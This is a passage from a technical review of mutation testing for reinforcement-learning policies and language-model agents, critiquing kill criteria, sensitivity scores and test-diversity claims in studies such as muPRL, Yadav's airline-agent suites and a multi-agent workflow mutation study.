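| Lander, PPO | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Parking, SAC | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.80 | – |
| Parking, TQC | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.96 | – |
| Humanoid, SAC | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 | – |
| Humanoid, TQC | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | – |

One of the clearest results came from the lander trained by PPO. When the planted fault was a shortened training run, the weak tests killed none of the pairs and the strong tests killed 70%. An agent that stopped training early had presumably learned to land after a gentle push but not after a hard one.

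Thomas and colleagues conclude that their mutants separate strong tests from weak ones especially well in complex tasks, where sensitivity ranges from 0.50 to 1.00. The lander and parking results support this, but the humanoid results are much weaker evidence. The humanoid sensitivity of 1.00 comes from three operators, on which the strong tests scored 0.22, 0.20 and 0.10, or about five kills in 29 pairs altogether. Sensitivity is 1.00 whenever the weak tests kill nothing and the strong tests kill at least one pair. The other humanoid sensitivity, 0.50, comes from one operator, for which the weak tests killed 10% of the pairs and the strong tests 20%. In both humanoid settings, the strong tests missed most of the planted faults.

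Setting negative values to zero also hides cases where the supposedly stronger tests did worse. On CartPole with DQN, the weak tests killed 90% of the pairs with a changed network update frequency, and the strong tests killed 80%. On RLMutation's mutants of the DQN lander, the weak tests scored 1.00 and the strong tests 0.82.

RLMutation's sensitivity was low because both sets of tests killed at least 82% of its mutants in every setting, which left little room for a difference. But muPRL had discarded its trivial mutants and kept the mildest usable version of each fault, and the paper describes no such selection for RLMutation. The two tools also used different rules for counting a mutant as killed. Applying muPRL's 90% rule to RLMutation's mutants would show how much of muPRL's advantage comes from more realistic faults and how much from better filtering.

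### Harder tests are not more varied tests

The strong set has twice as many tests as the weak one, which makes a given difference in failure rates easier to detect. The team also aimed the strong set's tests at each mutant's predicted weaknesses, while the weak set kept only the easiest quarter of a random sample. A plain random set of 100 tests would have been a more informative baseline, but the study did not include one.

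None of these differences concerns variety. A search that always picks the test with the highest predicted chance of failure can return many near-copies of one test, which is why INDAGO-Nexus added a second objective. The study therefore shows that hard tests can kill mutants that easy ones miss, but not that varied tests kill more mutants than equally hard tests that resemble each other.

The rule for a kill can give varied tests a lower score than concentrated ones. Suppose there are 20 mutants, each of which fails every test in its own region of starting configurations and passes everywhere else, and the original never fails. A tester who puts 100 tests in one region kills one mutant and scores 5%. A tester who puts five tests in each region makes every mutant fail five times, but five failures against none in 100 tests gives a p-value of 0.06, so this tester kills no mutants and scores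 0%. With six tests in each region, the p-value falls to 0.03 and the score rises to 100%.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have evaluated diversity-seeking testing methods for reinforcement-learning policies by the mutants they kill. Lin et al., Kang et al. and Betten et al. judged tests in other ways, and *Learning from the Test* cites muPRL but counts bugs instead.

A direct experiment would need two test sets of equal size that the original agents fail equally often, one drawn from many clusters of trajectories and the other from a single cluster. Thomas and colleagues have published muPRL's code, so another team could run both sets on its mutants.

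### Faults that change the kind of failure

Like RLMutation's reward-based definitions, Fisher's test can miss a mutant that fails as often as the original but in a different way. Suppose the original lander fails 10 of 100 tests because it comes down too fast. A mutant brakes properly but fails 10 tests because it slides into the edge of a crater. The counts are identical, so the p-value is 1 and the mutant survives. A mutant also survives if its fault causes some failures and prevents an equal number.

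Comparing the kinds of failure gives a very different result. The original has ten hard landings and no slides, while the mutant has no hard landings and ten slides. Fisher's test on those four numbers gives a p-value of about 0.00001. This comparison needs a reliable way to sort failures into kinds and, again, a control with unaltered agents. But with it, tests that reveal a new kind of failure could raise the mutation score even when the total number of failures stays the same.

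### Mutating language-model agents

Recent work has applied mutation testing to language-model agents, which handle a request by calling tools, such as a booking system, over several steps. The tester mutates the agent's instructions or tools and does not need to train a new model. Repeated runs can still differ, so the tester again has to separate the effect of a fault from chance.

*Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (Yadav, 2026) comes closest to scoring varied tests by whether they detect planted faults. Yadav put seven faults into an agent that handles airline customers' requests. One removed the tool that cancels reservations, and another made the agent always transfer the customer to a human. A suite counted as detecting a fault if the agent's pass rate dropped by more than 10 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval for the drop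 excluded zero.

Thinly spread tests cause the same problem for this criterion as in the example with 20 regions. If a fault can affect only b of the tests that the agent used to pass, out of N tests in total, it can lower the pass rate by at most b/N. Among 50 hand-written tests, the agent had passed three that needed the cancellation tool, so removing the tool could lower the pass rate by at most 6 points. All three then failed, but other results also changed between runs, and total passes rose from 25 to 27. Yadav also had a language model write 90 tests from the airline's policy. On the 12 that involved the tool, the pass rate fell by 67 points.

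Yadav then compared suites of 30 tests. A suite of only ordinary requests detected none of the seven faults. He drew 20 more suites of 30 that also included edge cases and difficult but legitimate requests. Across the 140 combinations of suite and fault, these suites detected a fault six times. Five of those detections were of the same fault, the forced transfer to a human, which a quarter of the varied suites caught. This is slight evidence that variety helps to kill mutants, since it rests almost entirely on one fault, and the varied suites also covered a different mix of policy rules.

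Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes a broader definition of a kill that could catch a change in the kind of failure. A mutant counts as killed if, in at least one test scenario, any of the following happens:

- the overall verdict changes, for example from pass to fail
- the pass rate changes by a statistically significant and large enough amount
- the distribution of outputs or of some feature of the runs, such as which tools the agent uses, changes significantly

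Under the third condition, the lander that slides would no longer survive, even though its failure count is unchanged. The condition would also kill a mutant that does the same job equally well in more steps, so a kill would no longer mean that the agent had become worse. False kills are also a risk. If a tester checks 50 scenarios and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is 92%, and the definition does not correct for this.

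Bhardwaj reports no mutation scores, but he did test a related way of detecting changes in behaviour. It reduces each run to 14 numbers, including how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and how long its answer was. A statistical test on these numbers had a reported detection rate of 86%, while a comparison of pass rates detected nothing because the pass rate was 100% throughout. Bhardwaj describes experiments with planted faults as in preparation. Without them, the 86% does not show how well the method separates real faults from harmless variation.

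*Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) reports scores for systems in which language-model agents pass requests to one another. In its main example, one agent receives an airline customer's message and passes it to a specialist that either answers questions or changes seats. Fourteen mutation operators remove or redirect these hand-offs, break tools, alter instructions, or lift restrictions on which tools each agent may use. The experiment covered ten workflows, 1,084 mutants and 29,601 agent executions.

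The study defines a kill in three ways. The first compares the hand-offs, the tools used and the attempts to use forbidden tools. The second compares the order of the steps and whether the agent completed the task. The third counts a kill only if the mutant successfully uses a tool that the original rules forbid. The table shows the share of mutants that each suite killed, out of those that at least one relevant test could kill.

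| Test suite | Change in hand-offs or tools | Change in steps or outcome | Forbidden tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests near the entry agent | 71.7% | 72.5% | 55.9% |
| One or two tests per agent | 56.0% | 56.3% | 50.3% |
| Random tenth of all tests | 48.8% | 50.6% | 40.1% |
| All tests | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mutants that could be killed | 983 | 1,010 | 177 |

The smaller suites missed about half of the faults that led to forbidden tool use. Kahani and Bagherzadeh explain that such a fault often leaves the final answer unchanged, and that an agent may not use the forbidden tool unless a test prompts it to. The separate safety criterion is useful because a count of failed tasks could miss these faults. The fall from 71.7% to 55.9% does not measure the criterion's effect, because the two percentages refer to different sets of mutants.

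The full suite gets a perfect score by construction, since a mutant is counted only if one of that suite's tests can kill it. The comparison also does not isolate the benefit of choosing tests well, because the suites differ in size. The random suite killed nearly half of the mutants in the first column with a tenth of the tests.

Each test ran three times on every mutant, and a mutant counted as killed only if at least two runs differed from the original's usual behaviour. This reduces the effect of chance but does not remove it. If an unaltered workflow departs from its usual behaviour in 20% of runs, at least two of three runs will do so about 10% of the time. Over ten such tests, the chance of at least one false kill is about two in three.
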